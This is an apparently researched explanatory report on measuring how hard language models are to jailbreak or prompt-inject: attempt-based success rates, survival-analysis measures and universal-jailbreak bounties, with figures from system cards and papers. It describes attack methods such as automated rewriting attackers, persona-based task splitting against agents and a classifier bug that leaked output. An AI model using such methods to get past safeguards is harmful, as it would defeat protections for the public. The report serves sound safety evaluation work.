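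The Beta assumption keeps a forecast from treating a goal as safe because a small number of attempts failed. If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, the natural estimate of p is zero, and a forecast based on it predicts that no number of attempts will succeed. But p might be 0.5 per cent, in which case at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches on 159 requests, across 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models and two judges. When they used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000, the natural estimate was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and the Beta-based forecast by 1.66. The largest error among the 12 Beta-based forecasts was about six points.

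They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a trained attack model had a higher success rate than random alterations at one attempt, but the random alterations were ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, random alterations had succeeded on 92.6 per cent of requests, compared with 75.2 per cent for the trained attacker. A company that tested only at k = 1 would have focused on defending against the attack that was less effective over many attempts.

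The method can also estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a given success rate, which is closer to what a developer wants to know about effort. Using data from 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that breaking 95 per cent of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

### The objection to the power law

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not fixed. He ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests against small open-weight models. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred, without leveling off. In his model, the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across goals. This distribution has fewer goals with p extremely close to zero than any Beta distribution, so the exponent for the decline in failures keeps rising.

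Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential curve. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests tested. Once attackers have broken all but the hardest request, the curve depends only on that request, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. When he drew random subsets of his 400 requests, the change came later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. It would also explain the result for Llama 3 8B, where attackers ran out of hard requests within the allowed number of attempts.

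Biroli fitted his model to the first 100 attempts and used it to forecast the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 attempts. His forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.7 on one language model and 2 on another. His forecasts remained more accurate when he changed the judge, and also when he fitted the model on half the requests and predicted the other half.

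The objection is sound, but for these models it affects numbers few people will need. On the smaller of the two models, the Beta forecast was just as accurate up to about 300 attempts, and beyond that point fewer than one request in 1,000 was still unbroken, so the model isn't resistant under either formula. Biroli also tested only models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most runs he added random noise to their internal representation of the request, which an outsider can't do to a commercial system. His main judge was poor. When people checked its flags on one model, they agreed with only 14 per cent of them, compared with 79 per cent for the stricter judge he used as a control.

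For a strong commercial model, it is best to forecast only a short way beyond the measured number of attempts. Feng and colleagues' tenfold extension is well supported, but a hundredfold extension depends on the shape of the distribution close to zero, where a small sample has almost no data.

### Working through the figures for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes results from the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark uses attacks that people wrote in a competition, from which Gray Swan kept those that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of attacks on Opus 4.5 as 4.7 per cent at one attempt, 33.6 per cent at 10 and 63.0 per cent at 100. Rates for rival models were as high as 92 per cent.

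The table compares the published figures with three assumptions about how the 4.7 per cent is spread over the goals. All figures are percentages.

| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 4.7 | 33.6 | 63.0 | not reported |
| All goals equally hard | 4.7 | 38.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4, β = 8.1 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 65.0 | 85.7 |
| 63 per cent of goals at 7.46 per cent each, the rest immune | 4.7 | 34.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

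The goals clearly differ in difficulty. If they were equally hard, 100 attempts would break practically all of them, but more than a third of the benchmark's goals remained unbroken. The 4.7 per cent success rate must come mostly from goals that are much easier to break than average, while others have a chance far below 1 per cent of being broken on each attempt, or no chance.

The Beta distribution fits much better, but not quite. With the mean fixed at 4.7 per cent, a Beta distribution that matches the result at 10 attempts predicts about 85 per cent at 100, and one that matches the result at 100 predicts about 27 per cent at 10. The measured success rate rose faster at first and then slowed more sharply. The model in the last row, which treats each goal as either fairly vulnerable or completely immune to this set of attacks, reproduces all three published numbers to within half a percentage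 point.

That row is only an illustration, and two invented parameters can easily fit three numbers. Still, it shows that the published figures can't settle whether the remaining 37 per cent of goals are immune to the stock or merely hard to break. Another 900 attempts would break none of them if they are immune, but more than half if they are merely hard, as in the Beta row. The two cases call for different decisions about release, and a developer could tell them apart by publishing the number of successes for each goal, or a result at a fourth, much larger k.

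### Attempt budgets in newer system cards

Anthropic no longer reports results on ART. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic replaced it with the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, again chosen because they had worked on several models. The highest attempt limit has dropped from 100 to 15.

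An attacker who draws from this stock succeeds against Opus 5 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, are 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 3.1 per cent with one attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15. If every scenario were equally hard, Sol's rate within 15 attempts would be 38 per cent, so its weaknesses are concentrated in some of the scenarios, as Opus 4.5's were on the older benchmark.

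The drop from 63.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 doesn't mean that the model became 30 times as hard to attack, because the attacks, the scenarios and the budgets all changed. The new set has about 40 attacks per scenario on average, so a budget of 100 would use them all up. Comparisons between companies also have problems, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants had attacked that model directly when they wrote the attacks.

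The new benchmark covers only prompt injection. The older card also had a chart that included jailbreaks and direct attacks by the user, and success rates rose for every model when Gray Swan added these. A low success rate for prompt injection is therefore weak evidence about how well the same model resists attacks by its own user.

Anthropic also tests with attackers that adapt. Shade, a Gray Swan tool, improves its attacks using search, training by trial and error, and ideas from people. For the browser test, Anthropic used attacks by professional red teamers. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on and the extra safeguards off. The last column gives the calculated number of scenarios that would have broken if the same successes had been spread evenly.

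| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken if equally hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

Attacks succeed at nearly the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but an attacker with 200 attempts breaks a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from that one scenario, which the developer could study and perhaps fix.

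Such small sets of scenarios leave a lot of uncertainty. If the 40 coding scenarios were a random sample of possible ones, 13 breaks would be consistent with a true share of breakable scenarios anywhere from about 20 to 48 per cent. In the browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios once Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only a true share above about 2.3 per cent, and only for these attacks at 10 attempts each.

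Safeguards can also help against an attacker who tries once without helping against one who keeps trying. In the 2025 card, Anthropic's safeguards cut Shade's success rate per attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in computer use by about a third, from 28.4 to 18.9 per cent, when the model's extended reasoning was off. They had no measurable benefit against an attacker with 200 attempts. The success rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7 to 92.9 per cent, a difference that could be a single scenario and is probably noise.

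The result of a test that allows many attempts isn't always an ASR@k. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combines known techniques and gets 100 attempts per environment. But it published a per-attempt rate, the share of the attacks the model encountered that succeeded. A reader who mistook this for ASR@100 would think the extension far safer than it was.

Most other developers publish less. Early in 2026 VentureBeat compared the documents for Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. OpenAI published prompt-injection scores but didn't show how they changed over repeated attempts, and Google described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates. A later VentureBeat comparison found that Meta's published figures, a fall from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent, came from testing its separate protective software on a public benchmark of 97 tasks.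 Buyers can't compare figures like these directly with Anthropic's.

Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1 although they block about 55 per cent fewer requests. Two sets of safeguards can be equally robust against one attempt but differ widely over 100, so a claim like this needs to state the number of attempts.

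### What the number of attempts leaves out

The formulas above assume that an attacker's 50th attempt is no better than the first. That is true of random alterations, and of random draws from a stock of old attacks. It isn't true of a person who reads the refusals and changes approach. If the chance of success on attempt j, after failing on all the earlier ones, is h(j), then

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k))

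An attacker whose first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and whose chance rises by one percentage point after every failure, has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding within 10 attempts. An attacker who stays at 1 per cent has a 10 per cent chance. Both have the same success rate at k = 1, so a forecast that extrapolates from that rate by assuming independent attempts would be the same for both.

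Anthropic's results suggest that this matters for current models. Against Opus 4.8, 0.5 per cent of single attempts from the fixed stock of injections succeeded, compared with 7.03 per cent of Shade's attempts in coding and 7.14 per cent in computer use. The scenarios differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to learning. For Opus 5 the gap was much smaller, with 0.2 per cent for the fixed stock, 0.56 per cent for Shade in coding and 0.54 per cent in computer use. However, Anthropic trained the coding version of Shade against earlier models and then used it to test the new one. If Opus 4.8 was among those earlier models, some of the apparent improvement is only because Shade had not trained against Opus 5.

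Old attacks have a similar weakness. If a newer model scores better on a fixed stock of them, it may be harder to attack in general or only better at refusing attacks written for older models, and ASR@k on that stock can't distinguish the two. Anthropic warns in both cards that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and in the 2025 card it expects determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better than the benchmark. In the 2026 card it also notes that its adaptive tests favor the attacker in one respect, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact deployment and risks detection with every attempt.

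ASR@k also doesn't account for how a universal jailbreak reduces effort by working on many requests once it is found. An attacker who makes 50 attempts at each of 20 goals could have the same ASR@50 as one who finds, in 50 attempts, a single method that works for all 20, although the second attacker did a twentieth of the work.

To measure ASR@k for people, testers need to count attempts in the order they happened. The counting formula given earlier ignores that order, so it would treat a lesson learned on the 40th attempt as if the person had known it from the start. Testers also have to decide how to count people who stop early. Suppose 100 people each try one goal with a budget of 10 attempts. Twenty succeed, 50 use all 10 attempts and fail, and 30 give up after three or four. Counting those 30 as failures gives an ASR@10 of 20 per cent, and leaving them out gives 29 per cent. If all 30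 would have succeeded by the 10th attempt, the true figure is 50 per cent.

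## Measuring the time to the first jailbreak

To measure the time to the first jailbreak, testers record how long each attacker worked, in attempts or hours, and whether they succeeded. An attacker who stopped without succeeding is censored, meaning we know only that they would have needed more attempts or hours than they spent. Testers therefore don't have to count people who stop early as failures or leave them out.

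Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis, a set of methods for data on how long something takes to happen. *Deep Survival Analysis* (2016), which applies these methods to hospital records, represents each observation as a time and a marker for whether it is censored. Testers likewise need to record how long each attacker spent and whether the attacker stopped before succeeding.

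### The survival curve and the hazard

The survival curve S(t) is the chance that an attacker still has no jailbreak after time t. The discovery curve, 1 − S(t), is the chance of having at least one by then. ASR@k is the value of the discovery curve at k, averaged over goals. The hazard is the chance of success in the next unit of effort, given no success so far. It is h(j) in the formula for attackers who learn. When testers measure time in hours, the hazard is a rate. If it is constant at λ per hour, then S(t) = e^(−λt) and the average time to the first jailbreak is 1/λ hours.

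Suppose ten attackers pursue the same goal and have 20 working hours each. Four succeed, after 1, 2, 5 and 12 hours, and the other six fail after using all 20. The survival curve starts at 100 per cent, drops by ten points at each success and ends at 60 per cent. No special method is needed to compute it, because everyone who failed worked the full 20 hours.

If two of the six quit early, one after 3 hours and the other after 8, the standard way to estimate the curve is the method Kaplan and Meier published in 1958. At each success, it multiplies the curve so far by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of people still working just before that success and d is the number who succeed at that moment.

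| Hour | What happens | Still working just before | Multiply by | No jailbreak yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Success | 10 | 9/10 | 90.0% |
| 2 | Success | 9 | 8/9 | 80.0% |
| 3 | One person quits | 8 | – | 80.0% |
| 5 | Success | 7 | 6/7 | 68.6% |
| 8 | One person quits | 6 | – | 68.6% |
| 12 | Success | 5 | 4/5 | 54.9% |
| 20 | Time runs out | 4 | – | 54.9% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the chance of success within 20 hours is 45.1 per cent. It counts people who quit among those still working until they stopped, then drops them. Counting them as failures would give 40 per cent, and leaving them out entirely would give 50 per cent.

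This is right only if the people who quit would have done about as well as those who carried on. That is doubtful for jailbreaking, since people often quit because they are making no progress. The true figure is 40 per cent if neither quitter would ever have succeeded, and 60 per cent if both would have. Paying everyone to work the full 20 hours removes the problem.

Ten attackers is also a very small sample. Even if nobody quits, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the 40 per cent estimate runs from about 17 to 75 per cent.

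### Averages that leave out the failures

The most common error in this kind of measurement is to average the time over successes only. For the ten attackers who all stayed to the end, this gives (1 + 2 + 5 + 12)/4, or 5 hours. But this average leaves out the six attackers who never succeeded, who worked 120 of the group's 140 hours.

Two other summaries use all 140 hours. The restricted mean counts each failure as 20 hours, which gives 140/10, or 14 hours. It equals the area under the survival curve up to hour 20. The other assumes a constant hazard and divides the total hours by the number of successes, which gives one success per 35 hours. Fewer than half of the attackers succeeded, so we know only that the median exceeds 20 hours.

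The average over successes can also fall when a model becomes safer. If the developer adds a safeguard that stops the two slowest successes, the average falls from 5 hours to 1.5, so the safer model looks easier to break. But the restricted mean rises from 14 to 16.3 hours, and the hours per success rise from 35 to 81.5.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of this kind. The paper introduced PAIR, an automated attacker in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAIR had up to 90 queries for each of 100 goals, and "queries per success" was the average over only the goals it reached. The target models are outdated, but the numbers still illustrate the error. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published ones, assuming that every failed goal used all 90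 queries.

| Target model | Goals reached | Published queries per success | Mean restricted to 90 queries | All queries divided by successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 88% | 10.0 | 19.6 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 41.5 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 58.2 | 121 |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 56.0 | 88.6 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 87.7 | 2,924 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 90.0 | No success in 9,000 |

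PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48 goals and Claude Instant on 3, but the published measure makes Claude Instant look easier to break because it leaves out the queries used on failed goals. With those queries included, a jailbreak of Claude Instant took about 24 times as many queries as one of GPT-4.

If the hazard is constant and a total effort E produces no successes, then with 95 per cent confidence a success takes at least E/3 on average. For Claude 2.1 this minimum is 3,000 queries, hardly more than the estimate for Claude Instant, so the test was too small to show that Claude 2.1 was harder to break.

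Medians can mislead in the same way. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated search for prompt injections, with up to 800 queries per scenario, and published the median number of queries to the first success, leaving out the scenarios that the search never broke. For GPT-5 Mini with a defence that marks the trusted text in a prompt, the search broke 47 per cent of scenarios and the published median is 73.5 queries. Since the search failed in more than half of the scenarios, the median over all of them is above 800. With another defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, the success rate fell from 75 to 69 per cent and the published median fell from 58 queries to 38. The medians alone would suggest that this defence made the model quicker to break.

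A median depends only on order, so requests that are never broken can be given a time of infinity. Hughes and colleagues did this for their 2024 attack, ranking those requests jointly last. Correlations between the models' rankings were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so the same requests tended to be hard on every model. Two tests that use different goals can therefore give very different times for equally resistant models.

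*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the restricted mean, under the name "average total attempts". The study compares ways of choosing which of 30 known attacks to try first, with at most five attempts per request. A success counts as the number of attempts it took, and a failure counts as five. With the most effective ordering, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 79.8 per cent of requests and took 2.40 attempts on average. When a classifier called Llama Guard protected the model, the figures were 34.6 per cent and 3.89. Averages over successes alone work out to about 1.7 attempts without the classifier and 1.8 with it, which would make the classifier seem to have made almost no difference.

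The restricted mean can't exceed the budget, so a score of 3.89 out of 5 can't be compared with a score from a test that allowed 50 attempts. It also doesn't estimate how long a success would take if attackers kept going. The constant-hazard figure does, but only if the hazard is constant. In the example with ten attackers, they worked a combined 43 hours in the first five hours and had three successes, or one per 14 hours. In the rest of the test, they worked a combined 97 hours and had one success. If the hazard were constant, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time, so four successes are too few to show whether it is constant. Even if it is, the 95 per cent interval around the estimate of 35 hours runs from about 14 to 128 hours.

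Published attacks give more reason to doubt that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. Nasr and colleagues report that their search usually made no further progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. In the scheduling study, a simpler ordering jailbroke the protected GPT-5.2 on 3 per cent of requests at the first attempt and 19 per cent within three, and the fourth and fifth attempts added none. Dividing all the attempts by the successes gives about 24 attempts per jailbreak, but the lack of new successes in the last two attempts suggests that someone who kept working down that list would need more.

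### One attacker or a crowd

The time to the first jailbreak can mean the time one person needs or the time until anyone in a group succeeds. If the hazard is constant, one can be converted to the other. For example, if each attacker has a hazard of 1/35 per hour and they work independently, ten attackers working at once have a combined hazard of 10/35 per hour. Their first jailbreak comes after 3.5 hours on average, and with 100 attackers the average is about 21 minutes. The average total effort is 35 person-hours in every case.

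If the hazard changes as people work, the conversion breaks down. A common formula for this is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^c)

where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when c = 1, rises over time when c is above 1, as it would for people who learn, and falls when c is below 1, as it would for people who get tired or run out of ideas. The chance that none of n independent attackers has succeeded by time t is S(t)^n, which is the same curve with s divided by n^(1/c). The crowd's first success therefore comes n^(1/c) times sooner than one person's.

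When people learn as they go (c = 2), 100 people find the first jailbreak only 10 times sooner than one person would, and use 10 times as much total effort, because most of them are still learning when it happens. With c = 0.5, they find it 10,000 times sooner and use a hundredth of the effort, because everyone is most productive in their early minutes. Nasr and colleagues' search seems closer to this second case. They suspect that extra queries would help more in parallel attempts than in a longer sequence.

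Differences in skill affect the time to the first jailbreak even if nobody learns or tires. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who needs 5 hours on average, while each of the others needs 500. A person picked at random needs about 450 hours on average. A group of ten with one expert needs 4.6 hours, so it is almost 100 times as fast, and it uses 46 hours of total effort. But if testers recruit ten people at random, there is a 35 per cent chance that they get no expert, in which case the group needs 50 hours. Two red teams of the same size could easily report times that differ by a factor of ten for the same model.

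The experts in such a mixture also succeed early and stop, so the hazard among the people still working falls, even though nobody's own hazard changes. The same effect makes ASR@k flatten as the easy goals run out. So a falling hazard curve alone can't show whether attackers are tiring or the experts have already finished.

All of this assumes that attackers work independently. If 100 people start with the same well-known tricks in the same order, they will find the first jailbreak no sooner than one person would, and will spend 100 times as many hours. If they share what they learn, they may do much better than independent attackers. The total hours from a bug bounty combine many people's work, so nobody can work out one person's time from them without knowing how the work was divided and how skilled the people were.

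The human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran shows how much the two measures can differ. They analysed 29 scenarios in detail, counting a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, and participants broke all 29. The most successful person who tried every scenario broke 75 per cent. Neither figure gives the success rate for a fixed number of hours, because several hundred people tried some of the scenarios and participants put varying effort into different ones.

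Developers need both kinds of time, because a jailbreak found by the crowd changes the odds for everyone else. Clymer and colleagues include this effect in a simulation of misuse. The simulation uses one curve for an attacker's chance of success over time against the protected model, another for a model without safeguards, and a distribution of how long attackers keep trying. When someone releases a universal jailbreak, every attacker who is still trying moves from the protected curve to the unprotected one.

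When the jailbreak comes out, the simulation finds the time on the unprotected curve at which the chance of success equals the chance the attacker has already built up, and continues from there. Suppose 100 hours against the safeguards give the same 30 per cent chance of success as 10 hours without them. Someone who has worked for 100 hours when the jailbreak comes out then continues from the 10-hour mark of the unprotected curve. This calculation needs the whole curve, including the part beyond the point where most testers give up, so a single average time would not be enough.

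### Restricted mean jailbreak discovery

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web browsers and email accounts. Its 176 test cases are 44 illicit tasks from an existing benchmark, each worded in four ways. For each case, one language model writes up to ten strategies, each with a harmless-looking persona and a plan that splits the task into steps. A second model carries out each strategy in a conversation of up to ten turns and rephrases its requests when the agent refuses. Two other instances of that model check each reply for refusals and completed steps. A strategy succeeds if the agent completes every step, and the test then moves to the next case.

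Here "time" is the number of strategies tried. Cases with no success after ten strategies are censored at ten. To sum up the discovery curve D(s) in one number, Talokar and colleagues define the restricted mean jailbreak discovery, or RMJD, for a budget of S strategies:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(S)

With S strategies, a case that the k-th strategy breaks adds S − k + 1 to the total, and an unbroken case adds nothing. The RMJD is this total divided by the number of cases. With ten strategies, it ranges from 0 to 10, and a higher number means the model is easier to jailbreak. If half of the cases break on the first strategy and the rest never do, the RMJD is 5. If the same half break only on the tenth, it is 0.5, although the success rate is 50 per cent both times.

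RMJD is nearly the reverse of the scheduling study's measure, average total attempts. Average total attempts equal S − RMJD + D(S), where S is the attempt budget and D(S) is the final success rate, so anyone who has the final success rate can convert one measure into the other. RMJD therefore has the same limitation: scores are comparable only when the budgets are equal.

Among five models from 2025, the attack succeeded within ten strategies in 85 per cent of English cases for Qwen3-Next, about 68 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 44 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 29 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was the same with fewer strategies, and the new measure, RMJD, gives much the same order. RMJD would matter more for models with similar final success rates.

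Talokar and colleagues also estimated how the attacker's language changes the hazard. They used a Cox model, which multiplies the hazard by a fixed factor for each language. A factor of 2 would mean that, at every stage, the next strategy is about twice as likely to succeed as it would be in English. Each task has its own baseline hazard, which matters because some requests are hard on almost any language model, as Hughes and colleagues found.

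For Gemini 3 Flash, the 95 per cent interval for Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08, and the intervals for Ukrainian and French were also above 1. For Qwen3-Next, the interval for Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74, partly because the model used its tools badly in other languages and didn't finish the task. No language made a clear difference for GPT-5.1. Five of the 18 intervals excluded 1, while chance alone would produce about one such interval. This is reasonable evidence that the language matters for some models, but not that less common languages are generally weaker.

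Those intervals are probably too narrow. The method treats the 176 cases as independent, but they are 44 tasks with four wordings each, and an agent that helps with one wording of a task will often help with another. Judge errors seem a smaller problem. A false success would make the recorded time too short, but when people checked a sample of verdicts, 99 per cent of the steps the judge had marked as complete really were.

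More importantly, a count of strategies may not reflect human effort well. One strategy can take anything from a few turns to ten. The attacking model learns within a conversation, but it writes strategies without information about how earlier ones fared. People usually choose their next approach based on what went wrong with the last, so their hazard may rise after failed strategies in a way that this attacker's can't.

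The unit also depends on which model writes the strategies. When Talokar and colleagues replaced the strategy writer, Gemini 3 Pro, with a smaller model, Qwen3-Next's average completion score on the illicit tasks fell from 69.7 to 58.8. Using a weaker model for the conversations and the checks changed the score by less than three points. Ten strategies from a good planner are more effective than ten from a poor one, and neither set can be converted into hours of human work. RMJD as they measured it can show which of two agents is jailbroken sooner by the same automated attacker. To estimate human effort with the same formula, testers would have to record people's working hours, including those of people who gave up.

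## Measuring the effort to find a universal jailbreak

Anthropic and AISI have both recorded how long people work on jailbreaks, but mostly in tests where the attacker has to find a universal jailbreak, which is harder than getting a first successful jailbreak.

### Harm that takes many questions

Writing a threatening letter takes one reply from the model, but an untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon needs help with many steps, and a wrong answer at any of them can stop the work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper, that a model seriously helps such a person only if it is reliable (because a beginner can't check the answers), answers the great majority of their questions, and goes into detail. A universal jailbreak provides all three.

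Sharma and colleagues roughly estimate the effect of safeguards by treating a scientific process as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They give each step a 95 per cent chance of success if the answer is as detailed as an unprotected model's, and 50 per cent if it has half the detail. Based on their best red teamer, they assume that Anthropic's safeguards let an attacker get the full answer 60 per cent of the time and half the detail 40 per cent of the time. Each step then succeeds 77 per cent of the time on average. A ten-step process succeeds 7 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without safeguards, and for 50 steps they estimate that safeguards reduce the chance of success by a median of about 100,000-fold. They assume that the attacker can't ask again after a failed step, but concede that a beginner often could, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

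OpenAI makes a similar argument about cyberattacks in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It says that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of turns to get meaningful help from the model, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model works less well and the attacker's cost rises exponentially. The cost rises exponentially only if a single block ends the run. If 90 per cent of turns get through, the chance of 100 turns in a row without a block is about 1 in 38,000, but an attacker who can resend blocked turns needs only about 111 attempts to get 100 turns through. Blocks are a serious obstacle if the attacker loses something each time, such as an account.

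The number of questions also determines whether a universal jailbreak is worth looking for. If a task needs n questions, a separate jailbreak for each takes c hours, and a universal one takes U hours, the attacker needs roughly the smaller of n × c and U hours. If c is 5 and U is 100, separate jailbreaks take less time for any task with fewer than 20 questions. The time to the first jailbreak is therefore a better measure of effort for short tasks, and U matters only for long ones.

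### How testers decide that a jailbreak is universal

Testers can't try every forbidden question, so they choose a few and ask participants for one jailbreak that works on all of them. Anthropic used ten questions in its first bounty and has used eight since. A language model grades each answer against a list of key points taken from the answers of a model with no safeguards. An answer passes if it scores at least half as many points as the unprotected model's answer.

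A test with so few questions can miss a universal jailbreak or count a method that is not universal. A method that works on 90 per cent of the questions in a category is universal by most people's standards, but it would get answers to all eight test questions only 43 per cent of the time, and to all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Attackers who know the questions in advance can also adjust a method until it works on those eight, and it may then fail on others in the category.

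Testers also use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, defines it as one that works on a majority of the target queries, but its results count an attack as universal only if it works on all eight. The paper calls an attack that works on more than five a "high-risk vulnerability", although every such attack would be universal under its own definition. Timm and colleagues use a threshold of more than 75 per cent of goals.

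OpenAI starts with a looser requirement, that a method should work on multiple examples, and then tries the promising methods on longer tasks. It ran the best universal jailbreak from an automated search on CyberGym, a set of computer-security tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With the safeguards off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the model solved 10.0 per cent using the jailbreak, and none after OpenAI's fixes. This is a better test of universality than eight questions, because the attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly during real work. The result also suggests that "universal" is a generous label, since a method that works on a tenth of the tasks would be far below Timm and colleagues' threshold.

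### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic's safeguards in these tests are constitutional classifiers. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content (the constitution), has a language model generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

The first version protected a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from June 2024, so the results describe an older system. Anthropic received 800 applications for the bounty and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, which meant they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic told them how the safeguards worked and which of their answers had passed, and for most of the programme it allowed one resubmission.

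Over two months, participants submitted 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Even the passing answers may have been less useful than their scores suggest, because many of the most successful reports reworded the question until it was nearly harmless or produced very long answers that happened to include many of the key points.

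Only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got an answer to the easiest. A universal jailbreak has to work on every question, including the hardest, so replacing one or two questions could change the test's result.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. It worked because a software error let through up to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, after a classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifiers themselves had worked. This is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but an attacker doesn't care which part of the system failed. The count for the whole system would be one universal jailbreak instead of none.

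The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Its resistance to attack is therefore not evidence of how well a product that has to answer nearly all harmless requests would resist.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader told them whether each answer had passed. According to Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

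Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak. Another's method was borderline, because it needed changes for several questions and passed the last one only when the attacker supplied parts of the answer. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions with jailbreaks that didn't meet the contest's criteria for universality. The demonstration therefore produced one, two or four successes, depending on what counts as a success.

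The denominator is debatable too. The 339 participants include only people who answered at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the system, in more than 800,000 chats and 10,000 hours. Anthropic wanted to count people with some jailbreaking experience, but its criterion leaves out experienced people who failed completely. The 3,700 hours are a fair estimate for people of proven ability, while the 10,000 hours are better for estimating how soon a crowd of strangers will break the system.

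Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack for reasons besides the grader. Anthropic would normally watch for suspicious users and update its classifiers, but it left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration.

### The later systems

Cunningham and colleagues kept the bounty format for four later systems. The table shows how many successful attacks people found in each system. It counts queries only from users whom the classifiers blocked more than 5 per cent of the time.

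| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities (more than five of eight questions) | Per million queries | Universal (all eight) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
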